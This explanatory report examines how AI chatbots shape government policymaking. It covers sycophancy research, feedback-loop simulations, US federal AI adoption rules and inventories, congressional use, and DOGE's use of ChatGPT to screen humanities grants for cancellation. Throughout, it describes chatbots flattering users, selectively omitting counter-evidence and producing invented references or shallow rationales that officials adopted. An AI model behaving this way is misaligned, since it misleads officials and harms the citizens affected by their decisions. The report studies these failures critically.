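# AI advice in government policymaking: how officials' views shape the answers they get, and how the answers shape officials

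## The path from an official's question to a policy, and back

AI advice in policymaking is the use of chatbots by ministers, agency staff and political advisers to research, draft, screen and justify public policy. A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation. A caseworker can, for example, paste in a stiff letter to a tenant and get a friendlier version in seconds. The chatbot runs on a large language model, which generates text from patterns learned in training. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes how the model takes all the text so far and estimates how probable each possible next piece of a word is. The model produces a long answer by repeating this step many times. Developers train it to match its data, which is not the same as training it to be right. The model keeps no memory between calls. If a chatbot seems to know the official who is typing,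 the product around the model has stored notes on the official and put them back into the text.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists four jobs that large language models can do for a policy team: collecting material from more text than the team could read, interpreting it, combining it into a first view for experts to question, and drafting. It describes the models as perhaps most capable at drafting.

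Officials have always had advisers who told them what they wanted to hear, and chatbots raise a similar worry. Chatbots tend to agree with the person asking, so officials may hear their own opinions repeated and mistake them for independent advice.

### One request, five steps

Suppose a hypothetical housing minister who favors a cap on rent increases asks a chatbot about it. The path from his question to a policy and back has five steps: his request, the chatbot's answer, his reading of that answer, the decision and its outcome, and the later adjustment of the chatbot.

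Suppose a minister types, "I'm planning a 3 percent cap on yearly rent increases, to stop greedy landlords. What does the evidence say?" This is a prompt, the text a user gives a chatbot, including any opinion or criterion it contains. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) distinguishes three places where a prompt can carry political content: a contested term, a loaded premise, and information about the user. The minister has supplied at least a loaded premise, and if he signs with his title and party, he supplies user information too. The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the chatbot's operator that users usually do not see. For example, the ministry's IT office may have told the chatbot to write plainly and to decline legal questions.

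The answer opens with praise for the minister's concern for tenants, then gives four arguments for a cap and, in the last line, one against it. This may be sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to favor the user's stated or apparent view beyond what the evidence warrants. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition in the field is giving answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. That works for questions with a settled answer, such as sums or capital cities, but less well for rent caps, where informed people disagree. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that does not need a factual error. An answer is sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the answer shifted toward it, and the shift made the answer worse in accuracy, scrutiny of the premise, stated uncertainty or the alternatives offered. By this test,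 the praise alone is not sycophantic, and neither is agreement if the evidence favors the cap. The four-to-one split is sycophantic if the model would have given an undecided civil servant three arguments on each side.

Political sycophancy is the same fault directed at the user's political opinion or identity. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish these two triggers. An aide who writes that bus subsidies waste money may get an answer that leans against subsidies. She may get the same answer if she mentions only that she works for a conservative member, because the model has inferred what she probably thinks.

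When the minister reads the answer, he is subject to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence for what one already believes. He rereads the paragraph about tenants who kept their homes and skims the one about landlords who sold up. Two other biases specifically concern advice from machines. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information shows it is wrong, as when a benefits clerk acts on a fraud warning from her software although the payslips on her desk are in order. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow automated advice when it matches one's prior view and discount it when it does not, as when a planning officer quotes the software's score if it supports the refusal he had in mind and calls it crude otherwise. If the minister has automation bias, a chatbot's answer against the cap could change his mind. If he adheres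 selectively, he would dismiss that answer but use an agreeable one in his speech.

The minister's staff turn the answer into a proposal. In the US federal government, a proposed regulation normally goes through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes the proposed rule, receives public comments and must answer the significant ones. For example, a transport agency that proposes longer rest hours for truck drivers hears from haulage firms and road-safety groups, then explains in the final rule why it did or did not change the hours. This process can bring in outside views even if the chatbot supplied none. Once the rent cap is law, rents, evictions and new building respond over years, and they also respond to wages and interest rates, so officials can learn only slowly and uncertainly whether the cap worked. The cap may still be a good policy, since a flattering answer can be right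 by luck, but the minister is wrong to count the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion when it only reflects his own.

In the last step, the developer or the ministry adjusts the tool. The developer can use preference training, which shifts a model toward the answers that human or automated raters prefer. Raters might make thousands of choices like picking the better of two draft replies to a citizen's complaint about a late passport. If they prefer agreement, the training makes the model agree more often. The ministry can rewrite the system prompt, change the documents that the chatbot searches, or buy a different product.

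### Three feedback loops

In a feedback loop, an output, here an AI answer or its effects, influences later inputs. In policing, the standard government example, software sends patrols to a neighborhood, the patrols record crime there because that is where they are, and the software uses the new records to send them back. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort such loops by the part of the system that the decision feeds back into, and find that a loop can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias. Three such loops could arise in the minister's case.

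In the *conversation loop*, an official and a chatbot reinforce each other. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a small mathematical model of this. In each round, the user states an opinion, the chatbot draws some relevant facts and reports one, and the user updates her belief exactly as probability theory prescribes. She starts undecided between a true and a false hypothesis. The chatbot chooses between two facts, each of which points toward the truth with probability 3/5.

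An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random, so the user hears a misleading fact 40 percent of the time. Now suppose the chatbot never lies but always picks the more agreeable fact. When the user has just voiced the false view, the chatbot can oblige her if at least one of the two facts is misleading, and the chance of that is 1 − (3/5)² = 64 percent. When she has voiced the true view, she hears a misleading fact only if both are misleading, a chance of (2/5)² = 16 percent. In the model she voices each view as often as she believes it. So if *p* is her confidence in the false view, her chance of hearing a misleading fact is

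0.16 + 0.48*p*,

which passes one half when *p* is about 0.71. Every fact shifts her odds by the same factor (1.5), so below that line she drifts, on average, toward the truth, and above it she drifts away. An undecided civil servant starts below the line. A minister who has campaigned for the cap may well start above it, and if he is wrong, a chatbot that tells him nothing but true things will make him more wrong.

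Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who at some point became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. The share rose with sycophancy, even when the chatbot could report only true facts. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did better but were not immune. The simulated users had no source of information except the chatbot, whereas a real minister has civil servants, newspapers and an opposition. The simulation does not show how much these would dampen the loop.

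In the *document loop*, a chatbot's answer enters an agency's files and later becomes a source for another answer. For example, an agency drafts a briefing on rent caps with a chatbot and files it. The next year, another official asks for a consultation paper, and the chatbot finds the briefing in the files and writes from it, so one answer now looks like two sources. This search-then-write method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports 1,528 simulations in which a model's search results included text it had written from its own earlier answer. In 79.6 percent of them, the model came to give essentially the same response every time, and the collapse began almost at once, even with only one such text among the results. The model also cited its own text more often than the original references, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Search tools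 may add to the effect. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) describes earlier studies in which neural search systems ranked AI-written text above human text with the same meaning, although older keyword methods showed no such consistent preference.

None of those results comes from a ministry's archive. The nearest parallel is in science. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI-written papers can compound existing distortions in the literature when they re-enter it, because null results and caveats drop out each time. The paper acknowledges that its numerical estimates are rough. Its firmer point is that without records of where a text came from, readers can't easily tell independent evidence from repetition. Government files need to record which paragraphs came from a chatbot for the same reason.

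In the *adjustment loop*, a government changes the AI whose answers it then relies on. For example, a minister's office that is tired of caveats might have the supplier add a line to the system prompt that puts affordability above other goals. A year later, the minister's successor asks about rent caps and gets warm support from a tool she believes is neutral. Fu and colleagues gave five models a political role through the system prompt and found that the role shifted the models' initial answers but hardly changed how far a user could then move them. If the same holds in government offices, the adjustment loop adds to the conversation loop rather than replacing it. The adjustment loop can also benefit the public, for example if a ministry compares the chatbot's rent forecasts with actual rents and corrects the tool to improve its advice.

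### Faults that resemble sycophancy

Many bad answers are not sycophantic. We can identify those that are by having a second minister, who opposes the cap, ask the same question and comparing the answers.

The chatbot might cite a study of rents in Vienna that does not exist. Either minister could be given invented facts like this, which engineers call hallucinations, and they may not support that minister's view. A sycophantic answer can include hallucinations, but as the arithmetic above shows, it doesn't have to.

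A chatbot with a fixed political slant gives both ministers answers that lean the same way, so the answers support one minister's view and oppose the other's. Fu and colleagues cite audits that often find a left-liberal tilt in language models, though the tilt varies with topic and wording. The minister who favors the cap would have to compare his answer with the other minister's to tell whether his chatbot leans left or is flattering him.

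Deliberate manipulation by a supplier is harder to spot by comparing answers, because it can look like a fixed slant or ordinary sycophancy. A company with money in rental property might instruct its model to argue against rent caps, and a company that wanted its contract renewed might make its model flatter everyone. Manipulation differs in being intentional, and the evidence of intent is in instructions, training records and company correspondence.

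### The Chancellor Trap

If these loops run for years, they may lead to the outcome Niu (2026) warns of in *The Chancellor Trap*, which argues that AI could cut a ruler off from reality while leaving him "the feeling of command." Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to process information and so to govern. A ruler can keep the full right to decide while the capacity to govern passes to whoever prepares his papers.

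Niu compares parts of today's AI systems to three episodes from imperial China. At the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, after which the rest were too frightened to contradict him. Preference training can likewise penalize unwelcome corrections. Under the Tang, palace eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor gained the power to decide which ones he saw first, much as search and ranking now decide which documents enter an answer. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each incoming paper, and the emperor, who had far too many papers, mostly approved what they had written. A fluent AI draft is similarly adopted as the decision because rejecting it means doing the work again. In Niu's example, a policymaker asks about a strategy he prefers, and the system detects his inclination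 and leaves out the counter-evidence.

The argument is suggestive, but it rests on a historical analogy rather than a measurement. Zhao Gao wanted power and could have people prosecuted, whereas a language model has no position at court to defend, and a minister who doubts its answer can call the statistics office. The young Qin emperor also laughed and said that the chancellor was mistaken, though the courtiers gave way. The analogy is strongest for the Ming secretaries, because they could gain influence without a plot, by writing good drafts for a busy man.

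Niu's data cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 observations. As a country's online public services improved, a public database became less likely to record any AI failure there in a given year. The main estimate is only weakly significant, and Niu concedes that the pattern would also appear if digitally advanced governments were safer. The data cover only what the public sees of AI failures and include nothing about what a ruler knows.

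### What would count as evidence

To establish that chatbots distort policy, a researcher has to show both that officials with opposite views get different answers to the same question and that these differences change the officials' decisions.

To test how officials' views affect the answers, researchers can keep the question and the facts fixed and change only the information the model receives about the person asking. A third version with no opinion in it provides a baseline, which helps separate the model's fixed slant from its response to the official's views. Some differences are appropriate, since a minister who asks for the best case for his cap should get a one-sided text. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have not drawn a clear line between sycophancy and personalization, the fitting of answers to a user's needs. A request for an assessment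 is therefore a cleaner test, because both ministers need to know the same facts.

For the decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide a usable design. Participants say which way they lean on a task. Chance then assigns them to no chatbot, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one, and afterwards they decide. The quantity of interest is the gap between the average choice of people who leaned one way and the average choice of people who leaned the other:

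effect of the chatbot = gap with the chatbot − gap without it.

One-sided answers do not, on their own, prove that decisions were distorted. Suppose officials rate the rent cap from 0 to 100, and without a chatbot its supporters average 70 and its opponents 30, a gap of 40. If the averages with a chatbot are 80 and 20, the gap is 60 and the advice has pushed the two groups further apart. If they are 60 and 40, the advice has brought the groups closer together. This can happen even when each side received a flattering answer, because that answer may still contain a fact the reader had missed. Conlon and Schwardmann found a narrower gap on average, even though the chatbot's answers measurably favored the user's side.

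The gap between supporters and opponents of the cap can also miss a chatbot's influence. A chatbot with a fixed slant could move both groups ten points in the same direction, changing every decision but leaving the gap at 40. A study therefore has to report where the averages end up as well as how far apart they are, and where a task has a correct answer, whether people came closer to it. Real policymaking is harder to test because a minister decides on a rent cap once, and nobody can observe what the same minister would have done without the chatbot.

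## How the US administration brought AI into government work

By the end of 2025, more than three-quarters of the large US federal agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. This figure comes from Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The administration achieved this by changing the rules in April 2025 and signing a series of very cheap contracts that summer, while it was also cutting staff.

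### The memoranda of April 2025

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it. They replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10 and M-24-18. President Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Brookings, a think tank, explains in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* that the revocation did not address what agencies had done under the order, so Trump signed another order to start a review of the inherited policies.

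In the memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to be "forward-leaning and pro-innovation" and to remove requirements that slow adoption. Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer and 270 days to write a policy on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Much of the older system survived, including the chief AI officers and a yearly public inventory of AI uses.

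Vought's memorandum changed the threshold for extra safeguards. Under Biden, the stricter rules applied to AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome affecting rights or safety. The memorandum applies them to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect. Software that in practice settles a benefits claim is high-impact, so the agency must test it before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and, where appropriate, let claimants appeal to a human. A chatbot's briefing on rent caps probably isn't, because the official can say he weighed it with other information and made the decision himself.

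Vought also lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, from traffic control to parole decisions. The list omits policy advice and the drafting of rules. It includes translation that directly informs an agency decision but not summaries of English documents, although a bad summary can mislead an official just as much as a bad translation. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Vought acknowledges that AI can create risk when it only informs a decision, and when the people deciding don't know how much it influenced them. He names seven sources of risk, such as misleading or discriminatory outputs. Sycophancy could count as misleading, but none of the seven deals with answers that change with the opinions of the person asking.

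According to the text in AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), contracts must let an agency regularly evaluate a system using test data that the supplier cannot see. An agency could use that right to test whether a chatbot answers the same question differently for two fictional officials with opposite views. M-25-22 also directs agencies to favor American products, avoid dependence on one supplier, and bar suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent.

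### A strategy and a one-dollar chatbot

On July 23, 2025, the administration released its AI Action Plan, a 28-page strategy. The plan is not formally binding, as Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) note in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*. Under the plan, agencies are to give access and training to every employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model, meaning one of the most capable available (quoted in Quartz, *ChatGPT and Claude are entering the U.S. government. Should we be concerned?*). The instruction is not limited to particular tasks, so it covers policy analysts as well as payroll clerks.

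The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, made AI affordable for agencies. On August 5, 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main purchasing schedule, a catalog of approved products that agencies can order. The next day GSA (2025) offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and on August 12 it announced the same price for Claude, open to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the schedule price had been $191 per user per year. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

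In September, GSA added Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 42 cents per organization. GSA said the agreement had its lowest price and longest term to date. All of these agreements are part of OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates once for the whole government.

Suppliers had good reason to charge so little, since, as Quartz points out, the business could become lucrative once the trial prices ended and employees relied on the products. In September 2026, with several deals due to expire at the end of the month, GSA began moving agencies to consumption-based access, in which they pay for what they use. FedScoop reported at the time that GSA had announced no renewal for Gemini or Claude, and that GSA claimed OneGov had saved nearly $1.7 billion.

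GSA also runs USAi, a service that lets agencies try models from several US companies without committing to one. Ryan Palmer, who leads its design, said more than 20 agencies were using it, ExecutiveGov (2026) reported in November. The Commerce Department has connected its data to USAi so that staff at the Census Bureau, for example, can query their own records through it. Commerce is also using AI to help project the outcomes of spending decisions, which is closer to policy advice than most uses agencies describe.

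Having a choice of models helps an official who wants a second opinion. If one company's chatbot slants its answers on tariffs, comparing them with another's might reveal the slant. The comparison would help less with sycophancy, since two chatbots that both tend to agree with the user would give him the same reassurance. The document loop becomes possible once a chatbot can search an agency's own files.

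### Grok, Claude and the Pentagon

In *The Chatbotification of the Federal Government* (2025), the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, objects that GSA's agreement brought Grok into civilian agencies despite the chatbot's record of racist and antisemitic output. The group also reports that the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Grok's maker, xAI, and with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It adds that in September 2025 the Pentagon's research chief wanted AI on all three million of the department's desktops within six to nine months.

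In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that future Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use," with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the administration told agencies across the government to end their contracts with the company. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 25 uses of Claude in the agencies' disclosures for that year, most of them at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

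Although this dispute was about weapons and surveillance, it changed which chatbot a State Department civil servant could ask about topics such as visa policy. A government can therefore alter the advice its officials get without meaning to. It can also do so deliberately, and the administration separately set political conditions on the models it buys in an order against "woke AI."

### Speed, savings and fewer staff

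The administration publicly promoted AI mostly as a way to save time and money. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, argued in a White House statement (2025) that agencies had fallen behind because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." Ueland described AI as a way to free employees for questions that need a person. He also suggested that agencies use it to check policy documents for consistency with "presidential direction and presidential intent." A document could pass that check even if the policy were unsound.

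Staff cuts were another motive. Hundreds of thousands of federal employees were laid off or took buyouts in 2025, according to a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government*. The Revolving Door Project reports that Barbaccia said AI was "100%" how the government planned to make up for lost staff. The Post article describes a Pentagon team that lost about 20 contractors and still had a mandatory report to deliver, which four people wrote with AI. Jake Glassman, a senior technology official there, said he would dare anyone to see a difference.

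Perhaps nobody could, but Glassman's test concerns how the finished report reads, and language models are good at writing polished prose. One of the 20 contractors might have found a bad number in a table or objected to a conclusion, and a reader of the final version can't know what the contractors would have caught.

Mia Hoffman of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Quartz that giving workers chatbots with little guidance may not improve efficiency much and could add new risks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on AI safety in the Biden administration, told the Post that the emphasis on speed may weaken safeguards. The Revolving Door Project calls chatbots "feeble substitutes" for experienced civil servants and notes that GSA later tried to rehire many of the people it had fired. It also cites a 2025 report by the administration's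 "MAHA Commission" on health, which contained made-up references generated by AI.

These complaints are mostly about errors and lost expertise. The cuts also matter for sycophancy, because they remove people who might tell an official he is wrong. An official whose economist took a buyout in March has one fewer such person, which puts him closer to the position of the simulated users of Chandra and colleagues, who could consult only the chatbot. This is an inference from a model, however, and it doesn't show that any agency has made worse decisions this way.

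### What the inventories count

The best public record of federal AI use is the inventories that agencies publish each year. In February 2026, the Post analyzed data posted by 29 agencies, which listed 2,987 active uses by the end of 2025, up from 1,684 a year earlier. In April, OMB published the consolidated file with 3,611 uses. HHS reported the most (447), followed by NASA (425), Veterans Affairs (367), Energy (340) and Justice (314).

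The growth in AI uses is real but easy to overstate. Government Executive puts it at 105 percent, starting from a 2024 total of 1,757. FedScoop puts it at nearly 70 percent, which fits a later 2024 total of 2,133. NASA's count alone rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to a change in reporting rather than a major change in use. Without NASA, the rise from the later 2024 total is about 51 percent.

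Many of the listed uses are also still plans or trials. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a privately rebuilt version of OMB's file, lists 1,040 uses as deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,479 as not yet deployed and 314 as retired. It gives no stage for the rest. The Post's "active" uses must therefore include many that nobody was yet using in daily work.

OMB's main topic areas do not include policy, so any estimate of how many uses involve it is rough. Four topics are largely clerical or technical: administrative functions (424 uses), IT (394), procurement and finance (90) and cybersecurity (53). Together they total 961 uses, about 27 percent of the list. Science is the largest topic, with 758 uses, and law enforcement and health account for several hundred more.

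A reader has to pick out the policy uses from the descriptions. The Post found at least 180 chatbots, about 6 percent of the uses it counted. Some only help employees book travel or fix a laptop, while others explain an agency's internal rules. Several agencies have similar tools that help write regulations or decide how to award contracts. The Administration for Children and Families, part of HHS, has two tools that search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programs.

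If we count every chatbot as a possible policy tool and add the known tools for screening and rule-writing, we get about 200 uses, or 5 to 7 percent of the list. The true number could be lower, because many of the chatbots do clerical work, or higher, because other kinds of AI can also influence policy. For example, a model's estimate of soybean yields can end up in a decision on farm aid.

### What the inventories leave out

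More seriously, much everyday policy work never gets its own entry. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) names 20 common uses that agencies may report collectively. These include writing first drafts of documents and briefings, summarizing long reports and searching agency information, as well as booking hotels and unlocking a phone with one's face. A department where 5,000 analysts draft briefings with Copilot can report all of it in one line. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) keeps individual and consolidated uses in separate files, so counting only the individual ones misses the common uses of a chatbot.

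Other uses do not appear in the inventories. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file them, and the other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. The inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies withheld details of 24 listed uses, and some published entries give little detail, such as one in which the Justice Department described the output of an FBI tool as "text."

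Even a complete inventory would not show whether AI systems were repeating officials' own opinions back to them. On OMB's form, agencies report what problem a system is meant to solve, what it produces and who supplied it, but not the prompts that officials typed or the answers they received.

The inventories show how agencies apply the "principal basis" test. Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact and judged that another 110 were not, although uses of that kind are presumed to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote about the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow." Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which she considers a much easier line to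 draw and which would cover the rent-cap briefing.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those with a risk label under Biden kept one under Trump's new test, while 32 lost it. The stated reason for more than half of the 32 was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Over 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the safety information that OMB requires. If agencies document their riskiest systems this poorly, they are probably not keeping better records of briefings that carry no label.

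### Congress

The inventories don't cover Congress, which makes its own rules. The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in the summer of 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Both chambers have also approved ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House has approved Claude. People familiar with the House's operations said one reason for its adoption of AI was that the executive branch, which Congress has to oversee, was adopting it rapidly.

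Members of Congress and their aides use AI for much more than fixing grammar. One Republican aide writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot, and the subcommittee he works for used AI to suggest witnesses and questions for a hearing. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up houses. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives across Alabama. He compares it to talking to an expert, but says you can't know whether it is entirely correct.

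House guidance forbids staff to give chatbots sensitive material, such as constituents' details, or to use them to create deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalize legislation. Staff may therefore use a chatbot to help draft a bill as long as a person finishes it. Staffers who break the rules can lose access, be fired or face worse, but nobody the Post asked could name a case of formal discipline. Most staffers said they didn't know the rules. A former senior Republican staffer said his office paid for ChatGPT and Claude and let people use them however they liked: "We just had a free-for-all." A staffer for Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a summary into the public record of a defense bill with the words "Claude responded" still in it.

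Some offices are stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin requires AI training, bars staff from using AI to generate final products such as speeches, and holds unannounced checks. The House's Copilot won't criticize parties or politicians, so staff can't use it to write attack lines. That restriction would not keep it from agreeing too readily that a member's own bill is a good idea.

One Democratic staffer's office has been exploring how to give a chatbot the member's past statements so that it can write in his voice. This makes sense for a speech, which should express the member's views. It would be a problem if someone then asked the same chatbot whether those views were right, because the statements it had been given could bias its answer.

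### The British approach

The UK government announced its own set of AI tools for civil servants in January 2025, called Humphrey after the senior civil servant in the television comedy *Yes Minister*, who was expert at steering his minister. Humphrey included Redbox, a general assistant for summaries and drafts, and some tools that government engineers built for particular steps in policymaking. Consult sorts responses to public consultations by theme, and Parlex searches decades of parliamentary debate so that officials can judge how members might receive a bill.

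A tool like Consult starts from what members of the public wrote, so officials' opinions have fewer ways to affect the results than in an open conversation. Officials still influence the results by choosing the consultation questions and deciding which themes matter.

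## Requests that already contain the answer

The wording of a prompt can settle the answer even if the chatbot has no tendency to flatter anyone. Suppose the housing minister asks whether a rent cap would save money for current tenants. It very probably would, so the answer is yes, but his question leaves out people still looking for a flat. If he asks whether rents are "unfair" without defining the word, the answer depends on which meaning the chatbot uses, and he won't know which one that is. If he asks for five arguments in favor, he gets five. If he asks for a one-line yes or no, there is no room to explain that the effect depends on how much housing gets built.

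None of this is sycophancy, because a minister who opposed the cap would get much the same answers if he typed the same words. He probably wouldn't make those requests, though.

In March 2025, a member of DOGE wrote a prompt with all of these faults and ran it on more than a thousand government grants.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds history books, archives, museum exhibits and documentaries. Expert panels review the applications, a council of outside members makes recommendations, and the agency's chair decides. The agency almost never takes a grant back. Adam Wolfson, who has worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cases, and in those he described, the recipient had broken the terms. In the first days of April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million.

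The details are public because grantees sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more, which described how DOGE had used ChatGPT.

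The exercise began in January 2025, when the president ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and "gender ideology." NEH staff rated the connection of each grant made since January 2021 to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On March 12, two members of DOGE's "Small Agencies Team," Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties and had no experience in government or with grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal," "gay" and "melting pot," and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants."

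Fox then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the staff had rated not applicable. He pasted in each description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the chatbot to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and adding a brief explanation. He did this for 1,162 grants, according to the exhibit list of the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. Fortune (2026) quotes a longer version of the prompt that also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description." Some answers in the court record contain those phrases, so either Fox added the ban later or ChatGPT didn't follow it.

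Because of the words "at all," a grant could get a "No" only if ChatGPT found no link to DEI, and some link is easy to find in a project about people. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. The president's orders barely described it either, as The Preamble's *ChatGPT Killed $100 Million in Grants* points out. Fox testified that he wanted "to pull out anything related to DEI," and he did not ask for evidence that a project was mainly about something else. The limit of 120 characters, roughly 20 words, left no room for such evidence.

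ChatGPT also received only the short description in a spreadsheet. It did not have the application, the reviewers' comments or the project's methods, and Fox and Cavanaugh did not read those either.

### What ChatGPT answered

A whaling museum wanted money to present the history of whaling and to design a visitor experience for a new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton. The word "inclusive" in its description of that experience was enough for ChatGPT to answer that this was in line with DEI principles.

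A historian was studying how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT summarized the project in one sentence and added "#DEI" without giving a reason. Its response, at nearly 180 characters, also exceeded the length limit.

A third grant was for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, the deadliest attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. ChatGPT's explanation was that the event had significantly affected Black civil rights. The film does concern a minority group, but it is a work of history that many people would not call a diversity program. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT because the film was "focused on a singular race."

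Two projects for veterans come close to a controlled comparison. One would have held discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT answered "Yes." The other offered war literature to veterans and, in separate forums, to West Texas residents, and ChatGPT answered "No" because the project "focuses on veterans." The projects differed in other ways too, but McMahon reasonably concludes that ethnicity explains the different answers.

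The "No" also shows that the prompt did not force every answer, though it made "Yes" very easy to reach. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT may also have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That would be sycophancy, which a chatbot can pick up in training, but the record contains no test of it. The prompt doesn't state an opinion on DEI, so an official who wanted a list of diversity programs to celebrate could have typed the same question and received the same answer about the whale skeleton. The prompt's wording is enough to explain most of the odd answers.

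Researchers could still check by running the 1,162 descriptions twice, once for a user who says she wants to cut diversity grants and once for a user who wants to expand them.

### From a spreadsheet column to a termination notice

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale." He combined them with the staff ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the acting chair of NEH. Nobody told McDonald that a chatbot had written the column. When lawyers later showed him examples, he said that some mischaracterized the grant or showed no connection to DEI.

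McDonald had objected to some of the cancellations at the time. On April 1, he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for canceling a project where the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but he conceded, "it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff sent the notices from email addresses outside the agency and typed McDonald's name at the bottom.

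One version of the notice told grantees that NEH was moving its money "in a new direction in furtherance of the President's agenda" and did not mention DEI. A scholar who received it could not have known that a chatbot had assessed her project, and could not have disputed the chatbot's one-line reason.

McMahon counts about 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. Of the grants that DOGE ended, 1,057 carried the DEI label. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) attributes all of the more than 1,400 terminations to ChatGPT's answers, which is too many by McMahon's count. Even 1,057 may overstate ChatGPT's part, because the final lists combined its answers with ratings by NEH staff.

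### The ruling of May 2026

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the grantees in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* without a trial, because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. She held that the mass termination was unlawful on three grounds.

The first was free speech. The government may choose its own message, and Congress may limit what a program pays for. But McMahon reasoned that NEH grants support the speech of private scholars, and that the First Amendment doesn't allow officials to withdraw this support because they dislike a viewpoint. She found that DOGE had done so to grants it associated with DEI, and had also penalized grants for their association with the Biden administration.

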